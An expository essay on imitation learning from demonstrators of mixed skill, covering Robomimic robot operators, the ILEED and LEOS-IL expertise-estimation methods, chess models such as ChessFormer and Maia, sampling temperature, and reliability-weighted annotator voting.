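The experiments on teaching people are only a rough guide to training models. A person who notices a gap in an explanation can stop and try to fill it. In Lachner and Nückles's study, 20% of comments from readers of the cardiologists' explanations connected the text to things they already knew, compared with 11% from readers of the students' explanations. Training by imitation gives a model no comparable reason to stop at a gap, because it rewards the model for reproducing the text as written.

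A novice may be unable to supply a missing step, whereas Mendes and colleagues' model could write out many of the steps when given the expert's solution. Omitting steps was harmful largely because it trained the model to skip work it needed to do. A more capable model might safely skip more, so whether a solution is too brief depends on the model as well as the writer.

Researchers could test this trade-off in models by having experts and beginners write correct solutions to the same problems, then adding the missing steps to half of each group's solutions. They could train one model on each of the four resulting sets and test all four models on problems similar to the training problems and on different ones. If experts' solutions help because of their ideas and hurt because they skip steps, the model trained on the experts' completed solutions should do best on the different problems and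 at least as well as the others on the similar ones.

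## Robot demonstrations from six operators

One widely used collection of robot recordings includes a skill grade for each operator, which allows a more direct comparison of expert and beginner data. Adding weaker operators' recordings to stronger operators' improved some robot policies and harmed others. Two methods, ILEED and LEOS-IL, are meant to improve on simple pooling by estimating each person's skill from the recordings. ILEED treats errors as random, so when most beginners share a habit, it can rate the only expert as unskilled. LEOS-IL can represent a shared habit, but someone has to identify the good behaviour, and its published tests used only simulated demonstrators.

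### Six people steering a simulated arm

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of demonstrations called Robomimic. Six people used their smartphones to steer a simulated robot arm while watching it in a web browser. Two were experienced (the "better" pair), two were adequate ("okay") and two were inexperienced ("worse"). Each person recorded 50 demonstrations of each single-arm task, giving 300 per task. In the hardest of these tasks, Square, the arm must pick up a square nut and fit it onto a rod.

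The recordings support the operators' grades, even though experience is an unreliable guide to skill. On the Square task, demonstrations averaged 185 steps for the better pair, 265 for the okay pair and 357 for the worse pair, or about 9, 13 and 18 seconds at 20 steps per second.

*Drifting Field Policy* (2026), which still uses the recordings as a benchmark, reports that they all show successful attempts. Even a "worse" operator therefore eventually gets the nut onto the rod, perhaps after missing it once or twice, so the recordings provide little evidence about learning from people who fail.

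### More data or better data

Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on different combinations of recordings and measured how often each policy completed the task. They compared several algorithms, including behavioural cloning with a memoryless policy, which chooses each movement from the current situation alone, and with a recurrent policy, which also uses recent steps.

Adding the worse pair's recordings to the better pair's hurt the memoryless policy but helped the recurrent one. On Square, the memoryless policy's success rate fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, while the recurrent policy's rose from 66.0% to 73.3%. With data from all six people, the recurrent policy reached 78.0%.

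Adding beginners' recordings doubled the amount of data, so the recurrent policy's improvement does not show that those recordings are as useful as experts'. A separate set of recordings by a single proficient operator helps to distinguish the effect of operator skill from the effect of more data.

| Recordings of Square | Number | Success of recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|
| Better pair | 100 | 66.0% |
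| Better and worse pairs | 200 | 73.3% |
| All six people, half their recordings | 150 | 60.7% |
| All six people | 300 | 78.0% |
| Proficient operator, half the recordings | 100 | 67.3% |
| Proficient operator | 200 | 84.0% |

A hundred recordings from the proficient operator were about as useful as a hundred from the better pair. Adding another hundred from the proficient operator raised success by 16.7 percentage points, while adding a hundred from the worse pair to the better pair's hundred raised it by 7.3. With 200 recordings in total, success was about 11 points lower when half came from the worse pair than when all came from the proficient operator.

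These are rough estimates. Each figure averages three training runs, which often differed by several points, and the researchers reported the best score each run reached during training. The benefit of the worse pair's data also disappeared when the policy used camera images instead of exact object positions. The recurrent policy then scored 60.0% when trained on the better pair's data and 57.3% when trained on data from both pairs.

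Memory probably helps because people's actions depend on what they were already doing. Two operators with the arm in the same position may be about to move it in different directions, and their last few movements can show which way each will move it. The worse pair's recordings are also longer, so they supply about two-thirds of the steps in the combined data.

Another of Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments suggests that the operators differed by more than random error. Their recurrent policy normally assigns probabilities to several alternative movements. When they allowed it to predict only one, its success fell from 78.0% to 58.0% on the six people's data, but only from 84.0% to 82.0% on the proficient operator's data. If everyone had been aiming for the same movement and missing at random, a single prediction near the average should have reduced success much less.

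Grades can also be a poor guide to how useful a recording is. In a two-arm task, operators worked in pairs, and each pair recorded 50 demonstrations. Policies that set short-term subgoals succeeded 35.3% of the time when trained on demonstrations from a pair with one better and one worse operator, compared with 24.0% for a pair of two better operators. There was only one pair of each kind, so the difference may reflect how those people worked together.

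Adding demonstrations recorded with a different goal can seriously harm a policy's performance. One experienced operator recorded 100 demonstrations of putting a can in a bin and 100 of throwing it away instead, from the same starting positions. The recurrent policy succeeded 70.0% of the time after training on all 200, compared with 97.3% after training on 100 purely successful recordings from the proficient dataset. Three methods that also received labels showing which attempts had succeeded scored 6.0%, 44.7% and 75.3% on the combined data, so the labels did not solve the problem.

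Later methods select recordings by their effect on the policy, regardless of who made them. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how much each demonstration raises or lowers the trained policy's performance. It reports that policies trained on a selection of less than a third of the data can match the best results on Robomimic. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) looks for data that reduce a policy's error on a small set of trusted demonstrations. In Robomimic simulations, it beat selection methods based on the features of situations and actions by up to 23.2%. Both methods need a standard of good performance, either test runs with known results or trusted demonstrations.

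### A noise level for each person and situation

ILEED needs no such standard, only a record of who made each demonstration. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. It assumes that there is one optimal policy and that each person follows it some of the time and otherwise acts at random:

P(action) = ρ × P(action under the optimal policy) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

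Here ρ is the person's expertise in the current situation. When ρ is 1, the person follows the optimal policy, and when it is 0, they pick every action equally often. For continuous movements, such as those of a robot arm, ILEED centers the person's movements on those typical of the optimal policy and makes them vary more as ρ falls.

ILEED calculates ρ from two lists of numbers, which researchers call embeddings. One list shows how much each skill matters in the situation, and the other shows how good the person is at each skill. ILEED multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a cook with a steady hand and poor judgment of heat could have a high ρ when turning the omelette and a low one when setting the flame. ILEED learns both lists from the data, so nobody has to name the skills.

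It learns them together with the optimal policy by maximising the likelihood of the recordings:

log-likelihood = Σ log P(recorded action, given the person and situation)

The sum runs over every recorded action. If a person's actions usually match the policy ILEED is learning, their ρ rises and their data gain influence. ILEED treats more of a person's actions as noise if they rarely match the policy. Fixing every ρ at 1 reduces ILEED to ordinary behavioural cloning.

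Beliaev and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a task that has three situations and three actions. In one situation, the optimal policy chooses one of the actions 80% of the time. Of the two people demonstrating, the one skilled in that situation also chooses it 80% of the time, but the other chooses it only 40% of the time. Cloning averages the two and learns to choose it 60% of the time, while ILEED can recover the optimal 80%.

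### When the data determine the policy

ILEED is not guaranteed to recover the optimal policy and people's expertise accurately, because different combinations of the two can predict the same behaviour. Suppose someone chooses among three actions 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. They might be a perfect expert following an optimal policy with those proportions. Or the optimal policy might always choose the first action, and the person might have a ρ of 0.7. They would then choose the first action 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Adding people does not necessarily help, because ILEED could lower everyone's ρ in that situation by the same factor.

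Beliaev and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is the only best solution if situations share skills in a way that rules out such rescaling. For example, turning an omelette in a hot pan might need exactly the skills that two other situations require separately, so a person's expertise in those two would determine their expertise in the third. If no rescaling of everyone's expertise across the three situations preserves these relationships, ILEED cannot replace the optimal policy with a sharper or vaguer one. The condition is easier to meet with more people, because the same rescaling has to work for all of them.

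The proof assumes that ILEED is given the skills each situation needs, that everyone sometimes encounters every situation, and that mistakes are uniform noise. It therefore doesn't show what ILEED would learn from people who make the same mistake.

### Robot arms and chess ratings

ILEED performed well when Beliaev and colleagues simulated mistakes that fit its assumptions. In one simulated world, an agent had to reach a target without hitting moving obstacles. One demonstrator acted competently 99% of the time, and nine did so 1% of the time. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 out of a possible 1, while cloning earned 0.18.

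In another test, each of three demonstrators was an expert at one task and acted almost entirely at random on the other two. The best demonstrator averaged 0.44 over the three tasks, but ILEED combined their strengths and averaged 0.70. This was the only experiment in which letting expertise vary by situation helped. For Square, the researchers gave each person a single ρ.

| Square data | Recurrent cloning | ILEED | Gain in points |
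|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| All six people | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0 |

ILEED did better than recurrent cloning on every subset of the data but only matched it on the full set, which covered the whole range of skill. Its gains were largest when both operators had the same grade. This pattern is strange for a method that works by detecting differences in skill. Some of the improvement may have come from other differences in training, since Beliaev and colleagues took the cloning results from the earlier study instead of running both methods themselves. The scores also varied from run to run by about as much as some of the gains.

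ILEED's skill estimates were more convincing in chess. Beliaev and colleagues took king-and-pawn endgames from online games between players rated 1,000 to 2,000. They divided the players into five equal groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator. Without access to the ratings, ILEED estimated expertise levels of 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329, from the weakest group to the strongest. These estimates rank all five groups correctly, which a random ordering would do once in 120 times.

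The gaps are tiny, especially between the top two groups, though Beliaev and colleagues note that small differences in accuracy can mean large differences in rating. ILEED infers its "optimal" policy from the players' own moves, so the weakest players' estimated expertise of 92% measures their agreement with that policy, not how often they found the perfect move. The policy was poor, losing the equivalent of 3.3 pawns per move by a strong chess program's evaluation, compared with 4.0 for cloning and 12.3 for random moves.

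### Three beginners outvote an expert

Agreement with an inferred policy measures skill well if the policy is good, but beginners who share a habit can change the policy. Suppose one expert and three beginners contribute equal amounts of data on a situation with four possible actions. The expert picks A, the best action, 90% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time. Each beginner picks B 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

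If the optimal policy always chooses the same one of four actions, then under ILEED a person chooses that action with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/4 and each other action with probability (1 − ρ)/4. Since ρ cannot be negative, ILEED cannot represent someone who picks the best action less than 25% of the time. The closest fit is ρ = 0, which means choosing at random.

If ILEED takes A to be the best action, it can fit the expert well with a ρ of 0.87. The expert's average log-likelihood per choice is

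0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.033 = −0.43

But the beginners pick A only 10% of the time, so each gets a ρ of zero and a log-likelihood of ln 0.25 = −1.39.

If ILEED takes B to be the best action, each beginner gets a ρ of 0.6 and a log-likelihood of

0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.94

The expert rarely picks B, so now the expert gets a ρ of zero and a log-likelihood of −1.39.

| | If A is best | If B is best |
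|---|---|---|
| Expert's ρ | 0.87 | 0 |
| Each beginner's ρ | 0 | 0.6 |
| Expert's log-likelihood | −0.43 | −1.39 |
| Three beginners' log-likelihood | −4.16 | −2.82 |
| Total | −4.59 | −4.21 |

B has the higher total and therefore the better fit, so ILEED selects it and wrongly infers that the expert acts at random. More data from the same people would strengthen this error. After 30 choices each, in exactly these proportions, B would fit about 100,000 times better than A.

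ILEED still has an advantage over equal pooling because it gives more influence to consistent people. With only two beginners, it would correctly choose A (−3.21 against −3.27). Cloning would still learn to choose B most often, 48% of the time against 37% for A.

Evidence from other situations can also help if each person has a single ρ across all situations. Suppose that elsewhere the same beginners share no habit and pick the best action only 40% of the time, while the expert picks it 90% of the time. If those situations make up most of the data, they will largely determine everyone's ρ. ILEED will then give the beginners less weight and choose A here as well (−5.06 against −6.66). But if the beginners pick the best action 70% of the time elsewhere, ILEED will still choose B. A shared habit is therefore most dangerous among people who are otherwise fairly competent.

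Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) acknowledge in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that ILEED treats people as noisy versions of experts. Their replacement, IRLEED, infers a reward and gives each person a rationality parameter β and a bias that changes how much reward that person thinks each action brings. The beginners' preference for B could then be a bias instead of noise.

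However, the data alone cannot show who is biased, because the same choices would be predicted whether the beginners overvalue B or the expert overvalues A. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is among the best-fitting solutions but say that it is not the only one. Preferring the solution with the smallest biases would favour the beginners' ranking here. With β fixed at 1, the expert acts as though A were worth 3.3 more than B, and each beginner acts as though B were worth 1.9 more than A. The shared reward that minimises the squared biases is the average of the four operators' values, which favours B by 0.6.

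### Two shared policies and an unknown blend

LEOS-IL, Pan and colleagues' mixture model, replaces ILEED's random noise with a second policy, which can have habits of its own. Each person's data are a blend:

person's data = α × data from the good policy + (1 − α) × data from the bad policy

People differ only in α, the share of their data that comes from the good policy. The blend covers both the situations people get into and the actions they take there.

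Nobody labels any action as good or bad, so LEOS-IL uses the identity of the demonstrator as a substitute label. In the example with actions A and B, the expert supplies a quarter of the data but 75% of the A choices (0.9 / 1.2). The expert also supplies 10% of the C and D choices and less than 2% of the B choices. A model that learns to guess who made each choice will pick up these differences. LEOS-IL converts them into a score, the probability that the choice came from the good policy. It works as follows:

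1. It starts with a random α for each person.
2. It trains the scoring model so that, given these α values, the scores predict who made each choice.
3. It sets each person's α to the share of their choices that score above 0.5.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, and starts again with new random values if everyone ends up with almost the same α.
5. An expert checks five of the labels. If most are wrong, LEOS-IL reverses all of them.

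In the example, suppose LEOS-IL reaches an α of 0.9 for the expert and 0.1 for each beginner. The scores that best predict who made each choice are then about 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.19 for C and D. Only A scores above 0.5, and A makes up 90% of the expert's choices and 10% of each beginner's. Step 3 therefore gives the same α values, and the procedure has converged on a correct description of the four people.

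The model could just as easily learn the reverse, with an α of 0.1 for the expert and 0.9 for each beginner. B would then score 1 and A would score 0, and the model would predict everyone's choices just as well. This is why LEOS-IL needs the expert's answers. The method also assumes that some recorded actions almost certainly come from only one of the two policies, as A and B do here.

LEOS-IL then trains a new policy in the environment, rewarding it for actions that score highly. During training, it keeps adjusting the scoring model, using the new policy's attempts as examples of bad behaviour and updating which recorded actions it classes as good.

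### Results with simulated demonstrators

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated bodies that learn to move: Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d. For each body, they trained a policy, saved an early version as the bad policy and used the final version as the good one. They then created six demonstrators, none of them human, by mixing data from the two policies in different proportions.

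In one test, the share of good data ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators. LEOS-IL estimated these shares almost perfectly and earned at least twice as much reward as any other method without labels showing which data were good. In a harder test, the shares ranged only from 5% to 15%, so the bad policy supplied 90% of the data overall. This is close to having one expert among many beginners who share the same habit.

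| Average reward in the harder test | Good policy | Bad policy | ILEED | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,266 | 1,377 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 4,030 | 3,768 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 42 | 34 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 5,639 | 554 | 605 | 2,962 |

ILEED scored about the same as the bad policy on all four bodies, as one would expect if it had learned the common habit. LEOS-IL did much better but usually still scored far below the good policy.

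The comparison favours LEOS-IL in some ways. LEOS-IL could practise in the environment, while ILEED had to learn from the recordings alone. The figures also average the last few versions of each policy, and ILEED's best version on Swimmer scored 255, more than LEOS-IL's average. But a designer who did not know the true reward would have had trouble telling which version was best.

Pan and colleagues also gave LEOS-IL the correct overall share of recorded actions to treat as good during practice, 50% in the easier test and 10% in the harder one. A real designer would have to guess this number, and guessing too high hurts performance. On Ant in the harder test, the reward fell from 5,932 to 3,664 at a share of 15% and to 1,757 at 20%. Guessing too low did little harm, since a share of 5% still gave a reward of 5,888.

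The largest limitation is that the data came from the kind of process LEOS-IL assumes, in which each demonstrator follows a different blend of two policies. The tests show that the method can separate two policies even when the bad one dominates, but not that the behaviour of six real people would divide in this way.

### What an expert's answers can settle

In the example with A and B, one correct answer is enough to get LEOS-IL's labels right. If an expert confirms that A is good, LEOS-IL keeps or restores the description in which the expert has the high α, even though the beginners supplied three-quarters of the data. In Pan and colleagues' experiments on Ant, asking one question worked about as well as asking five.

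Extra questions protect against labels that are wrong for other reasons. In the harder Ant test, about 10% of the labels were wrong before practice began. If the expert checked one label at random, a mostly correct set would have a 10% chance of being reversed. With five independent checks, the chance that most of the checked labels were wrong would be 0.9%.

But someone still has to choose the right expert. If one of the beginners answered the questions, they would probably say that B was good, and LEOS-IL would reverse a correct description. Identifying skill is still a much smaller problem than before, because the designer needs only one reliable person instead of a grade for everyone.

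The expert's answers also apply to every situation at once. Suppose beginners have a bad habit when setting the flame but are better than chefs at rescuing a torn omelette, because they have had more practice. LEOS-IL may group the rescues with the bad habit, since the same people do both. The expert's answers can label the whole group good or bad, but they cannot separate the rescues from the habit. A designer could ask about many situations and use each answer to correct the labels there, though this would take more than five questions.

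The two policies might also capture a difference in style, which was the biggest difference between people in the physics sorting experiments. For example, if some chefs fold an omelette and others roll it, LEOS-IL might use one of its only two policies for folding and the other for rolling. If an expert was then asked about a fold and said it was good, the system could treat every roll as a mistake.

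Finally, LEOS-IL cannot detect a habit that everyone has to the same degree, however many people contribute, because the habit doesn't help identify who made a choice. Detecting it would require an outside standard, such as whether the omelette was soft.

Robomimic's six operators would be a good first test of LEOS-IL on people, because researchers could compare the estimated α values with the operators' grades and completion times. But the test would leave out beginners who fail. All six operators got the nut onto the rod every time, so the "bad" policy might only be a slower way of doing the task.

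## Chess models trained on weaker players

ILEED and LEOS-IL both require information about who made each recording. Equal pooling doesn't require this, and in chess it has produced models that play better than anyone whose games they learned from. This works when players make different mistakes, because the model can favour the moves they have in common. When many players share a mistake, pooling makes the model repeat it more reliably. Maia, a family of chess models, avoids mixing players of different strength by predicting moves for a particular rating.

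### Outplaying everyone in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained several networks, called ChessFormers, on games from the website Lichess, using only players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500 for each network. A ChessFormer learns to predict what comes next in a game written as text. It is not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings, so the training is an example of equal pooling.

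The researchers estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. The networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500 when they almost always played the move they gave the highest probability. Elsewhere the paper gives the first network's rating as about 1450, but even a player with that rating should score about 93% against one rated 1000. The network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

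### Temperature

A network that predicts moves gives each possible move a probability. The simplest way to make it play is to draw moves at random in those proportions, so that a move with a probability of 20% comes up a fifth of the time. A setting called temperature, written τ, changes how strongly the draw favours likely moves:

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/τ)

A temperature τ of 1 leaves the network's move probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely moves, and near zero the network always plays the most likely one. This is the choice rule again, with 1/τ in place of β and the logarithm of the move's probability in place of its value. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the network more consistent, but the common moves it favours may not be the best ones.

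### Three players and one position

Suppose three players face a position with one good move, A, and three bad ones, B, C and D. Each player chooses A 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the first player chooses B, the second C and the third D. A network trained equally on their games will learn the average, which is 40% for A and 20% for each of the others.

If all three players make the same mistake, choosing A 40% of the time and B 60%, the network will learn exactly those proportions.

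| Temperature | Plays A if the mistakes differ | Plays A if the players share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

At a temperature of 1, the network is exactly as good as each player in both cases. At 0.1, it almost never makes a mistake in the first case and almost always makes one in the second.

Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote, but the network adds up probabilities instead of counting each player's favourite move. In the first case, every player's favourite move is a mistake, so A would get no votes in a majority vote. It wins because it is the only move that all three players sometimes choose. If two players shared mistake B and the third made a different one, A and B would tie at 40%.

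### When the theorem applies

Zhang and colleagues first prove that a network that has learned its data perfectly cannot outperform its best contributor when it samples moves at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, it plays each move as often as the contributors do on average, so its expected result is the average of theirs.

They then prove that the network can beat every contributor at a low enough temperature if, and only if, always playing the most likely move would do so. This condition holds in at least two cases, neither of which includes a shared mistake. In the first, a single player usually finds the best move but sometimes picks one at random, which is also how ILEED models mistakes. In the second, each player in a group plays perfectly in some positions and randomly in the rest, and the test includes positions from at least two players' specialities.

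The proofs also assume that data is unlimited and that every player faces every position equally often. But most chess positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the network cannot average several players' choices in them and has to generalise from similar positions.

The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games by the network with a cap of 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the network's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than five points in some. One would expect this if weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and if those mistakes vary from player to player.

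### The cap at which the effect failed

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity in the data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. The noisy-expert assumption may therefore hold over one range of skill and fail over the next.

To test this explanation, the researchers measured how varied players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times. Moves were most varied with a rating cap of 1000 and least varied with a cap of 1500, as the explanation predicts. But these positions come mostly from openings and endgames, and variety is only a rough guide to whether mistakes cancel out. Players could choose similar moves because they share a bad habit or because they have all found the best move.

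Another, simpler explanation is that something else, such as playing without seeing the board, may have kept networks of this size from getting much past 1500, since both successful networks stopped at about that level.

Zhang and colleagues found the same link between diversity and success in a simulation. Each of five artificial experts sorted data into ten classes using a slightly different, flawed version of the correct rule. A model that learned from all five beat the best of them when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low.

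### Mistakes that players share

Maia's developers had already noticed a similar effect. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain that each Maia model plays above the level of the people it learned from. They compare playing the version trained on 1100-rated players to playing a committee of them, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. This version was rated 1510 in a recent rapid game on Lichess.

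But averaging does not remove every mistake. In one position, the Maia models predict that players rated below about 1500 will make a tempting but wrong pawn move. When people make severe blunders, such as leaving their queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. In the positions where it does, the blunder is the model's most likely move, so lowering the temperature would make the model play it more often.

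In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote will not always help. They first tested the favourable case, using simulated experts who wrote paragraphs of facts about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the writing of 100 of these experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1.

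They also describe how equal pooling can work without a vote, if people contribute more on subjects they understand. If a lawyer writes ten correct answers about a point of law and three other people write two wrong answers each, the lawyer's answers outnumber theirs ten to six, even though the designer weights every answer equally. Simulations supported this, but the experts' false beliefs were still random, so the simulations did not test whether the method overcomes a shared misconception.

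In a third case, the model combines facts from different experts, none of whom knows all of them. If one expert knows who a person married and another knows where the spouse was born, the model may be able to produce the birthplace of the person's spouse.

A low temperature can also hurt performance when the data favour the right choice. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a model that learned to find its way through a simple network of paths from a teacher that usually made progress. The model had difficulty distinguishing some of the paths, so it spread its probability over them. A wrong path it had already tried then became more likely than any other single path, and the model kept returning to it. It reached the goal 15.0% of the time when it always chose the most likely step, compared with 79.8% at a temperature of 1.

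A model can also outperform its teacher for reasons other than averaging. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) gives a mathematical example of an AI agent that must get two decisions right. The teacher gets each one right 83% of the time, while the agent starts at 99% on one and 10% on the other. If imitation improves the agent's weaker decision faster than it worsens the stronger one, the agent's success rate rises from 9.9% to 82.0%, then falls to the teacher's 68.9%.

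### Winning as a known goal

The ChessFormer results show that equal pooling can produce a policy better than its best contributor, without any information about who is skilled. Zhang and colleagues compared temperatures and rating caps, not ways of pooling, so the results do not show that equal pooling works better than skill weighting. The caps also excluded all the stronger players, whose games might have improved the networks further.

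Playing strength also measures outcomes, in a game whose goal everyone knows. A high rating shows that a network wins games, but it doesn't show whether the network has inferred what the players wanted.

Suppose 60% of cooks take an omelette off the heat while it is soft and 40% let it brown. A robot trained on recordings of these cooks, with a low sampling temperature that favors the most common choice, will almost always serve it soft. If browning is a mistake, the robot has improved on the cooks, but if 40% of people like browned omelettes, it fails to reflect their preference. The recordings would look the same in either case. A chess designer can settle the question by checking whether the network wins more games, but there is no similar test for omelettes.

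### Rating as an input

A model can learn how players' moves depend on their ratings instead of averaging players of different strength. The first version of Maia did this with nine separate networks. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) trained each network on 12 million games between players in a single 100-point rating band, from the 1100s to the 1900s. Each network was most accurate for players in or near its own band, where it predicted 50.8% to 52.9% of moves.

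Weakened chess programs were much worse at matching people's moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited Stockfish to searching between 1 and 15 moves ahead, counting each side's move separately, and it matched 33% to 41% of people's moves. Every version matched stronger players better than weaker ones. So although stronger players plan further ahead, limiting how far a strong program searches does not make it play like a weak player.

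*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one. The network has 11 rating bands and learns a list of numbers for each during training. The numbers for the player's band and the opponent's band change which features of a position the network gives most weight. The designer can then keep the position the same and change only the rating.

This made the predictions more consistent from one rating to the next. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in about 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the nine separate networks. Changing the player's rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%.

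Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Chessformer* (no relation to the ChessFormers above), uses a continuous scale. It learns one list of numbers for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, then blends them:

input for rating *k* = γ × weak list + (1 − γ) × strong list, where γ = (5000 − *k*) / 5000

For a player rated 1500, γ is 0.7, so the input is 70% weak and 30% strong. On a shared test of about 884,000 positions, Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves and Maia-2 52.0%. No model can predict every move, because the same player may choose different moves in the same position.

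Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested a smaller version of Maia-3 on much stronger players. The table shows those results beside Maia-2's, but the two models were tested on different positions, so the figures can be compared only within each model.

| Model | Players' rating | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | Up to 1600 | 51.7% |
| Maia-2 | 1600 to 2000 | 54.2% |
| Maia-2 | Over 2000 | 53.9% |
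| Maia-3 | 2500 to 2600 | 62.4% |
| Maia-3 | 2700 to 2800 | 62.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2900 to 3000 | 59.8% |
| Maia-3 | Over 3000 | 61.1% |

### Setting the rating high

Giving a network each player's rating as an input can keep weaker players' shared mistakes out of its imitation of stronger players. Suppose that in one position, nine players rated 1000 choose move B 60% of the time and move A 40%, while one player rated 2000 chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%. A network trained on all ten players equally, without ratings, learns to play A 45% of the time and B 55%, so at a low enough temperature it almost always plays B. A network trained with the ratings can learn both patterns. Set to 2000, it plays A 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost always at a low one. The weaker players' games can still teach it the rules and common patterns.

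A model set to a high rating plays well, but below that rating. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, another model with a rating input, and tested it in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. Some versions only predicted moves, while others also searched ahead.

| Version of Allie | Rating setting | Strength against 2500-rated players |
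|---|---|---|
| Draws moves at a temperature of 1 | Same as opponent | 2136 |
| Always plays the likeliest move | 2500 | 2260 |
| Searches longer where people would think longer | Same as opponent | 2528 |

A perfect imitation of 2500-rated players would be as strong as they are, so the first version's 364-point shortfall comes from imperfect imitation. Always choosing the most likely move closed about a third of the gap. Adding search closed the rest, which suggests that the model could not reproduce strong players' calculations just by predicting their moves.

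Carlson reached a similar conclusion by combining Maia-3 with Stockfish's search, which raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1% in fast games by players rated over 3000. Maia-3's rating scale can be set as high as 4000, but no human is rated that high, so the model had no human games at that level to learn from.

Using ratings as inputs also requires good ratings. A designer who used job titles instead would get a model of how people with each title behave, including any mistakes they share.

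### What the rating changes inside the model

A model that imitates a beginner may represent the information needed for strong play without using it, or it may not represent that information at all. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this in Maia-2, using positions where the model blundered at a low rating setting and found the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and the rating setting had almost no effect on their accuracy.

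Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of move. On new positions, this raised how often the network chose the best move at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network therefore contained most of the information needed for a good move even when it played badly.

The rating setting does change other parts of the computation. Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2's internal state reflects a position's overall value more accurately at higher settings. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised Maia-3's setting from 700 to 2500 and found that later layers of the network contributed more to its choices. Litman compares this to how people come to plan further ahead, but a layer does not correspond to a move of lookahead, and the shift also occurred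 for quiet moves and blunders.

Maia-2 set to a low skill level resembles the undergraduates who knew about commutativity but matched equations by their digits. But it learned from players of every strength, so it may detect threats that a real beginner would miss. How accurately it predicts beginners' moves doesn't show whether beginners see the board as experts do.

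## Simulated teachers weighted by reliability

Maia can imitate strong players because every game it learns from comes with the players' ratings. Annotators who compare a chatbot's answers usually have no rating, so a designer who wants to give good annotators more influence has to estimate how good each one is and decide how much that should count. Both problems have neat solutions if annotators make independent errors, but many of the studies behind these solutions simulated annotators with independent errors. When annotators share an error, the same methods can rate them as the most reliable in the group.

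### How much a reliable rater should count

Suppose several raters answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a chatbot's proof is valid. Their errors are independent, each rater is right with a known probability *p*, and yes and no are equally likely at the start. By Bayes' rule, a yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a no vote divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the best way to combine the votes is to give each rater the weight

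weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and choose the side with the larger total. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62. One rater at 90% therefore outweighs three at 65% (1.86) but not four (2.48). If the better rater votes yes and three weaker ones vote no, the probability of yes is 58%. A fourth no lowers it to 43%.

A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. One who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20. If the designer knows to reverse this rater's answers, they are as useful as the best rater's.

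| Raters | Right with equal votes | Right with these weights |
|---|---|---|
| One at 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One at 90%, four at 65% | 84.2% | 90.4% |
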